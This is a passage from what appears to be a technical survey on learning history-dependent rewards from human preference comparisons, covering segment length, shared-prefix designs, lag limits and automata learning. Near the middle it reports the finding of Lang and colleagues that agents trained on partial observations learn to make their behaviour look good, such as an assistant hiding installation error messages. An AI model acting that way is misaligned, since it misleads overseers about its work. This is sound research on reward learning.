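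They also varied the length of the labeled segments while keeping the number of labeled steps about the same, for example by using 10,000 pairs of 64-step segments or 20,000 pairs of 32-step segments. Agents that learned from single steps became much worse as the segments grew, with most of the drop coming before about 16 steps. Agents that learned from whole segments stayed much more stable. Supporters of long segments take this to mean that credit assignment is partly a problem of how the agent uses the model, and that shorter segments aren't the only remedy.

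The experiments provide no direct evidence about memory. A program produced the labels from a skilled agent's judgment of each action in its current state, and a memoryless advantage model did as well as a transformer that read the whole segment (78.3% and 78.2%). The recordings also came from four agents of different skill, so good and bad actions rarely mixed within a segment. The researchers expect single-step weights to work better when quality varies from one action to the next, and they list segments of mixed quality as a weakness of their method. A successful episode of the treasure task could easily mix good and bad actions, with a visit to the key, a long detour and then the treasure. Equal weights would credit the visit to the key, but they would credit the detour just as much.

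### Scoring full episodes after training on segments

Training a reward model with memory on segments and then using it to score full episodes creates another mismatch. The model's memory is empty at the start of every segment, so if labelers know that the agent already has the key and prefer the segment with the treasure, the model learns that treasure is valuable even without a key.

Training the agent then requires a choice of how much history to give the reward model. Kim and colleagues give it the last 100 steps, the same length as a training segment, and use the reward it computes for the last of them. Once an episode has passed step 100, every reward the agent receives is therefore based on a full 100 steps of history. But when the reward model was trained, it computed a reward for every step in a segment, and only the last of these, or 1% of the rewards, was based on that much history.

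A fixed window also drops earlier steps that still matter. Suppose the spacecraft in Lunar Lander spends exactly 50 steps on the pad and then takes off. After 60 steps in the air, a window of 100 steps contains only 40 steps on the pad, and after 100 it contains none. A model that used only the window could no longer determine that the spacecraft had stayed on the pad long enough to be allowed to hover, although the episode could have hundreds of steps left.

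An LSTM could instead run from the beginning of the episode and keep its hidden state throughout, as Early and colleagues' LSTM did. If it had learned only from 100-step segments, it would have to carry its memory for up to five times as long as in training. It might manage this, since a switch that stays on needs no further changes, but small errors in the hidden state could build up. Training on whole trajectories avoids both problems, because every recording starts when there is nothing yet to remember and lasts as long as the episodes the model will later score. This is the strongest technical argument for whole trajectories, and it holds even if every labeler knows the full history.

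Longer segments can also help for reasons unrelated to memory. Adikari and colleagues gave each of their teachers 300 comparisons and tested segments of 50 steps, 35 steps and a single step. The longer segments worked better, and length mattered much more than whether the researchers chose pairs at random or by the model's uncertainty. Adikari and colleagues credit the additional context, but their reward is Markov, so the longer segments probably helped because each label covered more steps, as in *PEBBLE*.

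None of these experiments varied segment length for a reward known to depend on history. Early and colleagues used only whole episodes, and Kim and colleagues used 100-step segments throughout. *PAWS* and Adikari and colleagues varied the length, but only with Markov rewards. Researchers could test the effect directly in Key by cutting its 100-step episodes into segments of 10, 25 and 50 steps, collecting comparisons at each length, and fitting the same LSTM to each set. They would also need a second version of the task in which the state records whether the agent has the key. If longer segments helped equally in both versions, the improvement would come from the larger number of labeled steps. Only an additional gain in the original version would be evidence that the model had learned the connection between the key and the treasure.

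## The case for comparisons that share a prefix

Wilson and colleagues asked an expert to watch two short runs that started from the same state and choose the one closer to the behavior the expert had in mind. They modeled the choice by measuring how far each run's states and actions lay from what a target policy would have produced from that starting state. Because both runs start from the same state, any difference between them comes from the policies and from chance. Most runs lasted about ten steps, but those on a simulated bicycle lasted 300, which was only a few seconds of riding.

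The expert in the experiments was a program that knew a good policy. The learner succeeded in all four tasks. In the task where an underpowered car has to climb out of a valley, 50 well-chosen queries did as well as more than 500 random ones, because random policies often produced runs that were hard to tell apart. The starting state also mattered. From most positions the bicycle falls whatever the rider does, so the researchers started it close to balance, where good and bad riding look different.

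The target policy chose its actions from the current state alone, so the two segments only needed to start in the same state. When the reward depends on history, they need to share the same prefix, and a second prefix is still needed to learn how the history affects the reward.

### What cancels and what remains

Let p be a prefix and let x and y be two continuations of it. Write px for the trajectory that consists of p followed by x. Its value has three parts:

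V(px) = u(p) + u(x) + I(p, x).

The first part, u(p), is everything the prefix is worth by itself, including interactions between two events that both lie inside it. The second, u(x), is the same for the continuation. The third, I(p, x), adds up the interactions between an earlier event in p and a later event in x. Replacing x with y gives V(py). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the logit of choosing px over py is then

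L(p) = V(px) − V(py) = u(x) − u(y) + I(p, x) − I(p, y).

The prefix's own value, u(p), cancels because it counts equally on both sides of the comparison, so whatever the agent gained or lost before the branch point can't affect the choice.

Comparisons that share a prefix still mix each continuation's own value, u(x), with its interaction with the prefix, I(p, x). Suppose that after a prefix in which the agent visits the key zone, people choose two steps in the treasure zone over two steps in an empty corner 88% of the time, a logit of 2. It could be that each step in the treasure zone is worth 1 with or without the key, so that u(x) = 2 and I(p, x) = 0, or that the treasure is worth nothing without the key, so that u(x) = 0 and I(p, x) = 2. Any split that adds up to 2 predicts the same choices.

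More labels or continuations don't help separate u(x) from I(p, x), because adding I(p, x) to u(x) for every continuation x and setting all the interactions to zero leaves every choice after p unchanged.

### Crossing two prefixes with two continuations

In a crossed design, the designer takes a second prefix, q, that ends in the same recorded state as p, and has people compare the same two continuations after it. Subtracting one logit from the other removes u(x) and u(y):

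L(p) − L(q) = [I(p, x) − I(p, y)] − [I(q, x) − I(q, y)].

Under a Markov reward every interaction is zero, so this difference is also zero, whatever the reward of each step. The two prefixes must end in the same recorded state because a continuation must start where its prefix stops. If they ended in different states, the continuations would differ too, and their values wouldn't cancel.

In the treasure task, let p pass through the key zone and q avoid it, with both ending at the same point just outside the treasure zone. Continuation x spends two steps in the treasure zone, and y spends two steps outside it.

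| Prefix | Value of x after it | Value of y after it | Logit | Probability of choosing x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, with the key | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| q, without the key | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The logits differ by 2, the sum of an interaction of 1 for each of the two steps in the treasure zone. If treasure were worth 1 per step regardless of the key, people would choose x 88% of the time after both prefixes, and the logits would not differ.

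A two-step visit is better here than a longer one. A ten-step visit would give a logit of 10 after p, so a labeler would choose the empty corner about once in 22,000 comparisons. No realistic study could distinguish that from a logit of 8. With two steps and 100 labels after each prefix, the standard error of the difference in logits is about 0.37, so a true difference of 2 would be easy to detect.

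The same four trajectories also give the interaction if people compare px with qx and py with qy. The difference between those two logits is again 2, but each logit includes the difference between the prefixes' values. Suppose the detour to the key lowers the agent's reward by 6 points. Labelers would then choose px over qx 1.8% of the time and py over qy 0.25% of the time. Estimating the difference in logits from choices this rare takes far more labels than estimating it from rates of 88% and 50%. Sharing the prefix therefore helps mainly by removing the difference in prefix value, which can be large and is irrelevant to the interaction.

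### When the preference reverses

Subtracting logits is valid only if people choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, and they may not. For example, someone might care less about two more steps of treasure after a long, successful run than after an empty one. This person might choose the treasure 88% of the time after a poor prefix and 60% after a rich one, so the logits would differ even if the reward were Markov.

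A reversal is stronger evidence. Suppose people prefer px to py but qy to qx. Under a Markov reward, V(px) − V(py) and V(qx) − V(qy) both equal u(x) − u(y), so the same continuation is better after both prefixes. A Markov reward therefore cannot produce this reversal under any monotone link, meaning any rule that makes the more valuable trajectory the more likely choice.

The treasure task as described has no reversal, because the preference for x after p only weakens to indifference after q. Exact indifference would also contradict a Markov reward, but no finite number of labels can distinguish it from a very weak preference. A designer can produce a reversal by making the other continuation, y, worth something. If y includes a coin worth 0.5 per step, x leads by 1 after p and trails by 1 after q, and people choose x 73% of the time after p and 27% after q. The difference between the logits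 is still 2, because the coin's value cancels.

In the Timer task, treasure switches from −1 to +1 per step after step 50, so people's preference can reverse with the length of the prefix even when the prefixes end in the same place. After a 30-step prefix, a two-step visit to the treasure is worth −2, and people would choose it 12% of the time. After a 70-step prefix, the same visit is worth +2, and they would choose it 88% of the time.

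The same people should judge the continuations after both prefixes, because the majority preference can reverse even when no individual's does. For example, if one labeler chooses x 90% of the time after p and 60% after q, and another chooses it 40% of the time after p and 10% after q, on average they choose x 65% of the time after p and 35% after q. Yet the first labeler prefers x after both prefixes, and the second prefers the alternative after both.

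Utility theorists call the property under test preferential independence. It holds when a person's ranking of options does not depend on the features the options share. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) apply a version of it to trajectories in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*. Their running example is a crossed design, in which an agent can reach the same state by two routes and then continue in two ways. Their memorylessness axiom requires that if someone prefers one continuation to another from a given state, they also prefer it after every route to that state, and vice versa, so a reversal between routes violates the axiom.

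Memorylessness turns out not to guarantee a simple sum of rewards. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that it allows a value of the form

u(tτ) = r(t) + m(t) u(τ),

where t is a single transition, τ is everything that follows, and m(t) is a positive multiplier on the value of everything after t. Suppose x is worth 1 more than y on its own, and a transition in p has a multiplier of 3. The logit is then 3 after p and 1 after q, a difference of 2 with no reversal. Discounting has the same form. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) gives an axiom under which preferences correspond to a Markov reward with a discount between 0 and 1 that may vary from transition to transition. With an ordinary discount of 0.9 per step, a prefix that is ten steps longer shrinks the gap between two continuations to 35% of its size, so a designer should normally use prefixes of equal length. The Timer task is an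 exception, since there the length of the prefix is the history in question.

Whether a multiplier counts as memory depends partly on the definition. A multiplier makes the value of later steps depend on earlier ones, which breaks the standard model of summed rewards. But it never changes which continuation is better, and Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show that an agent with memoryless preferences can act optimally by looking only at its current state. For training an agent, a reversal of the preference between continuations matters more than a change in its strength, because only a reversal requires the agent to remember something to choose well.

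Ruling out multipliers requires a stronger axiom, additivity. Under additivity, changing the shared route inside a lottery over trajectories never changes which lottery is preferred. Preferences between lotteries show how strongly one trajectory is preferred to another, which the Bradley–Terry model infers from how often people choose each side. A difference of zero between the logits is the counterpart of additivity in choice data. Unlike the reversal test, this condition depends on the model being right.

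### Varying the lag

A crossed design measures an interaction at one lag. To see how the interaction changes with time, the designer can keep q and the continuations fixed and move the earlier event to different points in p. The prefix stays the same length, and the steps between the event and the branch point contain nothing of value. Each position gives another estimate of L(p) − L(q), and plotting the estimates against the lag shows how quickly the event's effect fades.

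The curve is flat in the treasure task, where the difference is 2 whether the agent visited the key zone five or eighty steps before the treasure. If the interaction lost 10% of its size with every further step, a difference of 2 at the shortest lag would fall to 0.70 after ten more steps and to 0.08 after thirty. After p, people would choose the treasure 88%, 67% and 52% of the time at these three lags, and distinguishing 52% from the 50% after q would take thousands of labels. Weak effects at long lags therefore take many labels to measure even when the prefix covers them. Long segments have the same difficulty, plus noise from everything else in the segment.

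Some memories end at a particular event instead of fading, so the steps between the remembered event and the branch point need care. In the coffee example, the order stops mattering once the robot has served the coffee. If a delivery happens between the order and the branch point, the measured interaction drops to zero, which could look on the plot like a memory that lasts only a few steps. A third prefix, with both an order and a delivery, would distinguish a memory that ends at delivery from one that fades.

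The curve also looks the same whether the labeler has forgotten the key by the time the treasure appears or the treasure has lost its value. Repeating the comparisons with an on-screen symbol that shows whether the agent has the key would distinguish these explanations, because the symbol prevents forgetting without changing the treasure's value.

### Histories as states of a machine

The discussion so far assumes that the designer knows which earlier event to vary. If the designer does not know, the crossed design can still help by grouping histories that lead to the same later values. The hidden state h then only has to record the history's group.

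Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, defines these groups for a person choosing plans of consumption over time. After each history, the person has conditional preferences, which rank the possible plans from that point on. Two histories are in the same group if they end in the same physical state, the person is indifferent between following any given plan after one and following it after the other, and both conditions still hold whenever the same next step extends both histories. Haskell proves that, under certain conditions on the preferences, no smaller memory could reproduce those preferences step by step.

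Computer scientists use a similar idea to learn finite-state machines, or finite automata. Dana Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) keeps a table with prefixes as rows and continuations as columns, and treats two prefixes as the same state if their rows match. It fills the table by asking a teacher for the value of each sequence. In *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023) presented REMAP, an algorithm that uses comparisons instead of these values, and used it to learn reward machines.

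In REMAP, each table entry starts as an unknown. The algorithm uses the teacher's comparisons between pairs of sequences to sort all the sequences in the table by preference, and it merges the unknowns of sequences that the teacher ranks equally. If the row of a prefix extended by one step matches no existing row, the algorithm adds a new state. If two prefixes have matching rows but the same next step leads to different rows, it adds a column for a continuation that separates them. Once the table has neither problem, a constraint solver finds numbers that fit all the comparisons, and the algorithm proposes a machine. The teacher either accepts the machine or returns a sequence that it gets wrong, with its correct value, in which case the process continues.

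The treasure task shows how this works. Suppose the teacher judges a sequence by the reward of its last step, and the possible steps are "key," "treasure" and "elsewhere." Every one-step sequence earns 0, so the first proposal is a machine with a single state. The teacher returns "key, treasure," with a value of 1. The algorithm adds rows for "key" and "key, treasure," and finds that the empty prefix and "key" have matched so far but lead to different values after a step of treasure. It therefore adds a column for that step:

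| Prefix | Followed by nothing | Followed by treasure |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 |
| Key | 0 | 1 |
| Key, treasure | 1 | 1 |

The three distinct rows correspond to the three states of the correct machine. The first two rows match until a continuation includes the treasure, and adding the column that separates them means adding one continuation to a crossed design.

Hsiung and colleagues prove that REMAP finds the smallest correct machine. If that machine has n states and v possible values, REMAP proposes at most n + v − 1 machines, which is four in this example. The number of comparisons grows at most in proportion to m n² ln(m n²), where m is the length of the longest sequence the teacher returns as a correction. They tested REMAP on 14 tasks, such as delivering coffee and mail to a room or gathering materials in the right order to build a tool, in two simulated worlds. The teacher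 was a program that knew the true machine, and REMAP recovered that machine every time. Sorting N different sequences took about 0.21 N ln N comparisons, or roughly 1,460 for a thousand sequences. In a second version, the teacher checked proposals only on random sequences. REMAP then sometimes stopped with the wrong machine, but its success rate approached 100% as the teacher checked more sequences.

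These results assume conditions that labelers rarely meet. The teacher never contradicts itself, and its corrections include exact values. The relevant events are known in advance, so the algorithm doesn't have to discover that the key zone matters. A sequence's value also depends only on the machine's final state, while labelers in the standard model judge the sum of all rewards. That sum can keep growing with every step in the treasure zone, so a machine with finitely many states can't represent it. REMAP also compares sequences with different prefixes when needed, so its guarantees don't extend to a designer who uses only shared-prefix comparisons. Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries*, combine comparisons with labels indicating whether a single sequence is acceptable. These labels can supply information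 about a whole history that comparing its continuations leaves out.

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, drop the assumption that the relevant events are known. They learn from an agent's behavior instead of from preferences, but the same logic applies. If an agent that acts optimally for the hidden reward machine behaves differently in the same state after two histories, the histories must have left the machine in different states. They also show that if there are S recorded states and the machine has at most k states, histories of S × k² steps contain all the available information. Any longer history passes twice through the same combination of recorded state, true machine state and guessed machine state, and removing the loop in between changes nothing. For a grid of 16 cells and a machine with four states, the limit is 256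 steps, although nine steps were enough in their patrol task.

Finding informative pairs of histories was harder. In a warehouse task with a pickup point, a drop-off point and a danger zone, more than 150,000 candidate machines fit everything the agent did after histories of up to three steps. The researchers kept 10,000 of them and searched for pairs of histories that ended in the same cell and split a sample of candidates as evenly as possible. With a sample of 100 candidates, all 15 trials found the correct machine by the time histories reached 12 steps. Random pairs had ruled out almost no candidates even at 20 steps. A designer who crosses prefixes at random should expect similar trouble, since most pairs of histories differ in ways that don't matter.

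### Value that belongs to the prefix alone

Cancelling u(p) also removes information that a designer may need. Suppose the agent breaks a vase on its way to the key. In every comparison that branches later, the vase is broken on both sides, so the labels don't show that people mind. An agent trained on these comparisons would have no reason to avoid breaking vases. The labels also don't show the effect of an interaction between two events that happen before the branch point.

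Haskell's definition shows why conditional preferences cannot fill this gap. They rank plans only within a single history, so they can't be used to tell whether a plan is better after one history than after another. People might rank every continuation the same way, and with the same strength, whether a vase is broken or intact. Crossed comparisons would then put both histories in one group, which is harmless when deciding what to do next but wrong when deciding whether to break the vase.

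The remedy is to place some branch points early enough that one continuation breaks the vase and the other goes around it. If the branch point is at the first step, the prefix is empty and the comparison is between whole trajectories. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show that, for preferences that satisfy additivity, comparisons from a single starting state are enough in principle, because the value of any later stretch is the value of the route and the stretch together, minus the value of the route alone. Late branch points are still useful in practice because they isolate small differences that would be hard to detect between full trajectories. Designers therefore need branch points spread over the whole episode, each with its own labels.

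### Resets and matching states

To make a shared prefix, someone has to return the environment to the branch point and run it again. Wilson and colleagues assumed a simulator that could start from any state they chose. In a deterministic environment, replaying the recorded actions also works. The treasure task has random noise in its movement, so replaying the actions would lead to a slightly different place, and the designer would have to save the state at the branch point and restore it. This is routine in a simulator but difficult with a physical robot, where a person may have to put every object back by hand. It is easy with text because a program can copy the beginning of a language model's answer exactly.

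A crossed design also needs two different prefixes that end in the same recorded state. This happens often on a grid, but in a continuous space like the square of the treasure task, two recordings almost never end at exactly the same point, so the designer has to steer the agent to a shared point or place it there. The designer could also splice the recording of x onto a different prefix, but this is valid only if the hidden history does not affect events, as in the treasure task. If the key opened a door, a continuation that goes through the door could not follow q, and one of the four trajectories would not exist.

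Finally, labelers have to know what happened in the prefix and take it into account. People tend to ignore what two options have in common, and in a shared-prefix comparison that is the entire history. A labeler who ignores it will give the same answers after p and after q, and the difference between the logits will be zero even if the reward depends on history. A reversal can therefore show that history matters, but a difference of zero is evidence against history dependence only if the labelers paid attention to the prefix.

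## Which dependencies a segment of given length can reveal, and what overlap adds

Two events in a 25-step clip can be at most 24 steps apart. If labelers judge only what they see, as Christiano and colleagues told theirs to, their choices can reveal no dependency with a longer lag. If they guess what happened before the clip, their choices reflect a mix of possible histories, and a reward fitted to those choices can be badly wrong.

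### The lag limit

To state the limit, let the interaction term depend on the lag, and write g_d(xₜ, xᵤ) for two events with lag d = u − t. A labeler who judges only what is in segment A gives it the score

W(A) = Σ f(xₜ) + Σ g_d(xₜ, xᵤ),

where both sums run only over steps inside A. Now take two rewards that have the same f and the same g_d at every lag below L, and that differ only at lags of L or more. They lead to identical choices between all segments of L steps.

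This is because any two steps in a segment of length L are at most L − 1 apart. Every interaction in W(A) therefore has a lag below L, where the two rewards agree, so W(A) is the same under both rewards for every segment A. The choice between A and B depends only on W(A) and W(B), so the choice probabilities are the same for every pair.

The proof holds for any rule that turns scores into choices, not just the Bradley–Terry model, and for any number of labels and any overlap between segments. It also covers interactions among three or more events if the lag is measured from the earliest event to the latest.

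In the treasure task, suppose labelers compare 25-step clips. These clips cannot distinguish the true reward from one in which the key expires, so that treasure gives points only if the agent visited the key zone in the previous 24 steps. An agent trained on the expiring-key reward would keep leaving the treasure to fetch the key again, wasting about eight steps per round trip. The labels are equally consistent with an even worse reward, in which the agent loses 1 point per step at the treasure once 25 steps have passed since it visited the key zone.

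Labelers can get around the limit in two ways. Someone who watches several consecutive clips from one run may remember the earlier ones, in effect watching a longer segment. Labelers may also look ahead and count the reward they expect after the clip ends, as Assmus and colleagues assume and as *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) also assumes. Such a person might prefer a clip in which the agent picks up the key because they expect the agent to reach the treasure later, however long that takes. Their choice would show that the key is worth having, but not which later event makes it valuable.

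### When labelers guess the missing history

Suppose a labeler compares two steps in the treasure zone with two steps in an empty corner, and thinks it equally likely that the agent has the key or doesn't. Someone who knew would choose the treasure clip 88% of the time with the key and 50% of the time without it. A labeler who settles on one of these guesses for each comparison chooses the treasure clip with probability

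0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.69.

The logit of 0.69 is 0.80, so a Markov reward fitted to these choices gives the treasure zone 0.40 per step. An agent trained on the fitted reward receives 0.40 per step in the treasure zone with or without the key and nothing for visiting the key zone, so it loses 0.40 for every step of a detour to the key. It learns to go straight to the treasure, where its true reward is 0 unless it happens to cross the key zone on the way.

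Labelers might instead average the two values in their heads before choosing. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, assume this in their model of people who see only part of what happened. The treasure clip then has an expected value of 1, the labeler chooses it 73% of the time, and the fitted reward is 0.50 per step. The two ways of guessing diverge as clips get longer:

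| Steps in each clip | Chance of choosing treasure, one guess at a time | Fitted reward per step | Chance of choosing treasure, averaged value | Fitted reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 0.47 | 62% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 69% | 0.40 | 73% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 75% | 0.22 | 92% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 75% | 0.11 | 99% | 0.50 |

A designer could find out which description fits by showing clips of different lengths, but neither kind of labeler produces a usable reward, because both fitted rewards give positive reward to an agent that enters the treasure zone without the key.

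Lang and colleagues prove that if the learning algorithm assumes labelers saw everything, it trains the agent to maximize how good its behavior looks to them. In their example, an assistant installing software learns to hide error messages, because people who see no error assume the installation may have worked. The agent in the treasure task doesn't have to hide anything, because the clip already leaves out the evidence.

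If a designer modeled the labelers' beliefs correctly, the choices would determine the value of each trajectory up to a constant and up to any change that cancels out in the labelers' averages. If labelers give each history a 50% chance, raising the value of treasure with the key and lowering its value without the key by the same amount leaves every average unchanged. A reward of 1 with the key and 0 without it therefore produces the same choices as 0 with the key and 1 without it, or as 5 and −4, so the choices don't show whether the key raises or lowers the treasure's value. Labelers who settle on one guess at a time reveal slightly more, since a treasure worth 0.5 in both cases would give a choice probability of 73%, instead of 69% for rewards of 1 and 0. But they also make the same choices when the values with and without the key are swapped. A crossed design avoids the problem only if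 the labelers see the two prefixes.

Labelers' accurate beliefs about the agent's behavior offer some protection. Lang and colleagues show that if labelers knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly, maximizing how good its behavior looks to them would be the same as maximizing its true reward. But labelers would have to update their beliefs as the agent changes. If it fetches the key in half its episodes, a 50% guess is right on average. Once it learns to skip the key, labelers who still assume 50% will keep rewarding it.

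Labelers' guesses can also change which clip ranks highest. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's choices but isn't among the model's inputs. They prove that, with hidden context, the standard fitting method ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of being chosen over the others. Suppose labelers compare three ten-step clips, one with the agent in the treasure zone, one with it in an empty corner, and one with it collecting coins worth 0.4 per step. If the agent has a 50% chance of having the key, the treasure clip is worth 5 on average and the coin clip 4. But suppose labelers guess whether the agent has the key each time they compare two clips. They then choose the treasure clip over the coin clip 51% of the time and over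 the corner clip 75% of the time, an average of 63%. The coin clip averages 74% because labelers almost always choose it over the corner clip, so the fitted score ranks it above the treasure clip.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of possible values for each option instead of a single value. A wide range indicates that the model lacks some relevant information, but the designer of the treasure task couldn't learn from it that the missing information concerns the key.

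### How many pairs of events overlapping windows contain

A designer can take windows of L steps that start every S steps, instead of cutting a recording into clips end to end. If S is smaller than L, neighboring windows overlap.

A window of length L contains two events at steps t and t + d if it starts anywhere from step t + d − L + 1 to step t, a range of L − d steps. Since a window starts every S steps, at least one must start in this range if L − d is at least S. Every pair of events with a lag of up to L − S therefore falls inside some window, provided the last window reaches the end of the recording. At lags between L − S and L, only a fraction (L − d)/S of pairs fall inside one. For windows laid end to end, S equals L, so the fraction is (L − d)/L at every lag below L.

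With 25-step windows, the share of pairs that fall inside at least one window is:

| Lag | A window every 25 steps | Every 5 steps | Every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 24 | 4% | 20% | 100% |
| 25 or more | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Overlap helps most at lags just under L, where end-to-end windows miss nearly all pairs of steps, but it also means much more viewing. With L = 25, a 100-step episode gives 4 windows laid end to end, 16 if a window starts every 5 steps, and 76 if one starts every step. Labeling the 16 windows means watching 400 steps, while watching the whole episode once takes 100 steps and includes every lag up to 99.

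In the earlier example, the agent picks up the key at step 10 and stands in the treasure zone from step 30 to step 49. End-to-end windows of 25 steps separate the key from all the treasure steps. If a window starts every five steps, the one starting at step 10 contains the key and the first five treasure steps. The other fifteen come at least 25 steps after the key, so no 25-step window can contain both the key and any of them. A single window would need to be 40 steps long to contain the key and all the treasure steps.

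A chain of overlapping windows cannot reveal a dependency between events too far apart to fit in one window, because the proof of the lag limit applies to any collection of segments, however much they overlap. Suppose one window shows the key and some middle steps, and the next shows those middle steps and the treasure. The labeler of the later window doesn't see the key, and what another labeler saw in the earlier window doesn't affect their judgment.

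Chains do work when something in the middle steps preserves the earlier information. Suppose the person who ordered coffee repeats the order every ten steps until the robot serves it. A delivery then comes at most ten steps after the latest order, so 11-step windows can contain both, however long ago the first order was. Or suppose the key opens a gate in front of the treasure, and the record shows the gate opening. Labelers then only have to connect the gate with the treasure, and the agent can learn from its own attempts that the gate needs a key. In general, a window is long enough if its steps are enough to work out the hidden state h.

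The key in the treasure task is a silent flag, because nothing recorded after the agent leaves the key zone shows that it has the key. The charge in the Charger task and the passage of time in Timer are silent too.

### Methods that crop and chain segments

Several methods create overlapping segments from labeled ones without collecting new human labels. In *SURF*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2022) take each labeled pair of 60-step segments, cut both segments to the same random length between 45 and 55 steps, choose a random starting point for each, and keep the original label. The lengths must match because the model adds up rewards over each segment. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the method by cutting several shorter pairs from each labeled pair instead of one.

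SURF combines cropping with pseudo-labeling, which uses the model's own confident predictions as labels for pairs that nobody has judged. With both added, *PEBBLE* needed 400 labels instead of 2,500 to teach a simulated robot arm to open a window. On a walking robot with 100 labels, cropping improved results with or without pseudo-labeling, and did better than adding noise to the recorded states or rescaling them. Park and colleagues tried four ranges of crop length, and all of them helped, although the widest did slightly worse than the next widest.

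The labels in these experiments came from a program that used the benchmark's own reward, so the experiments can't show what cropping does to a history-dependent reward. Suppose that in the treasure task the agent picks up the key at step 5 of a 60-step segment and stands in the treasure zone from step 31 to step 40, and the labeler prefers this segment. Every crop keeps the treasure, but if each crop length and starting point is equally likely, about half the crops lose the key and still count as preferred. Cropping also can't reveal a longer lag than the original segment does, because a 55-step crop contains fewer lags than the full 60 steps.

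Other methods link comparisons by using the same clip more than once. This places many clips on one scale, because logits add along a chain of comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model. If two clips differ in score by 6, labelers choose the better one 99.75% of the time, so a hundred labels would probably be unanimous and give little information about the size of the gap. Adding two clips evenly spaced between them allows three comparisons with a gap of 2 each. Labelers choose the better clip 88% of the time in each comparison, which is easy to measure, and the three gaps add up to 6.

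*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses such links to build ranked lists. It places each new trajectory by binary search, comparing it first with one in the middle of the list and then with one in the middle of the remaining half. In a list of nine groups, this takes at most four comparisons. An earlier method, SeqRank, makes only partly ranked lists, which average fewer than three groups, against about nine for the new method. The new method also trained better agents. *Binary Reward Labeling* (2024) tests how learning algorithms perform when clips are reused. In one of its settings, 80% of the pairs include a clip that also appears in other pairs. In another, each pair gets ten labels.

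These chains rely on each clip having the same score in every comparison. That is reasonable if labelers judge only what they see, but less so if they guess a new history for each comparison. Linking clips also doesn't make them longer, so the lag limit stays the same.

### What comparisons identify when the reward has no memory

Skalse and colleagues proved that comparisons between segments of every length determine a Markov reward. They assumed a finite number of states and a reward R(s, a, s′) for each transition from state s to state s′ by action a, with rewards discounted by a factor γ below 1 at each step.

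The proof compares a one-step segment with an empty one. The empty segment has a score of 0, so the log-odds that the labeler prefers the single step equal its reward times a known constant that reflects how consistent the labeler is.

Labelers compare segments only with other segments. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), for example, the two segments of a pair always have the same length and starting state. If they are one step long, adding the same amount to every reward available in a state changes no choices, so labelers reveal which action is better in each state but not which state is better to be in. Longer segments can also leave some rewards undetermined. If a robot always alternates between two rooms, every two-step segment includes one step in each, so comparisons of these segments can't show how the reward is divided between the rooms.

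In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people compare clips with the same start, goal and obstacles. The paper acknowledges that such choices don't uniquely identify the reward of each step. Labelers also give their reasons, and the model is trained to predict them. In the treasure task, "it had the key" would be very informative, but only from a labeler who saw the agent pick up the key.

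Comparisons of whole trajectories determine a Markov reward up to a change called potential shaping:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here Φ assigns a number to each state, with the same number k for every starting state and 0 for states where the episode has ended. Along a trajectory, the added terms cancel except for −k, so every total changes by the same amount. For example, suppose Φ is 1 in the key zone and 0 elsewhere, and γ is 0.9. The agent then gains 0.9 when it enters the zone, loses 0.1 for each further step inside and loses 1 when it leaves. After discounting, these amounts add up to 0. Comparing whole trajectories also can't determine the reward of any transition that the agent can never reach.

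The ambiguity rarely matters for training, because potential shaping never changes which behavior is best, as Andrew Ng and colleagues had proved in 1999.

Much of this information comes from labelers' mistakes, since the frequency of errors shows how close two scores are. Skalse and colleagues show that perfectly consistent labelers reveal only the order of the segments, which sometimes provides very little information about the reward. If the first step of every episode has a positive reward and all later steps have zero reward, any positive value for the first step gives the same order. In other cases the order is enough to determine the reward up to scale, for example when taking one action is as good as taking another twice.

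Skalse and colleagues leave rewards with memory to future work, but part of their argument still applies to them. Lang and colleagues explain that each choice probability determines the difference in value between two trajectories, so unlimited comparisons determine every trajectory's value up to a constant. This holds however the value arises, including from interactions at any lag. But comparing segments of at most L steps leaves all interactions at lags of L or more undetermined, and the expiring key example shows that this can change the agent's behavior.

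With a history-dependent reward, short segments can detect potential shaping, which whole trajectories can't, but whole trajectories can detect interactions at long lags, so neither is strictly more informative. Skalse and colleagues prove that when each of two data sources reveals something the other can't, the two together always identify more than either does alone, which supports collecting both. If the designer could collect only one, whole trajectories would be the better choice in theory, because what they can't determine doesn't affect which behavior is best. But the theory assumes that people compare every possible pair many times. Even with two possible actions per step, a 100-step episode allows about 10³⁰ sequences of actions, so the reward model would have to generalize from a tiny fraction of them.

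## What each label tells as segments grow longer

A longer segment can contain interactions between events that are further apart in time, but people can watch fewer long segments in the same time. Critics of long segments add that each label carries less information, because one segment is often much better than the other and because many more events could explain the choice. Neither problem would matter with unlimited labels, but most studies collect between a few hundred and a few thousand.

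### Lopsided comparisons

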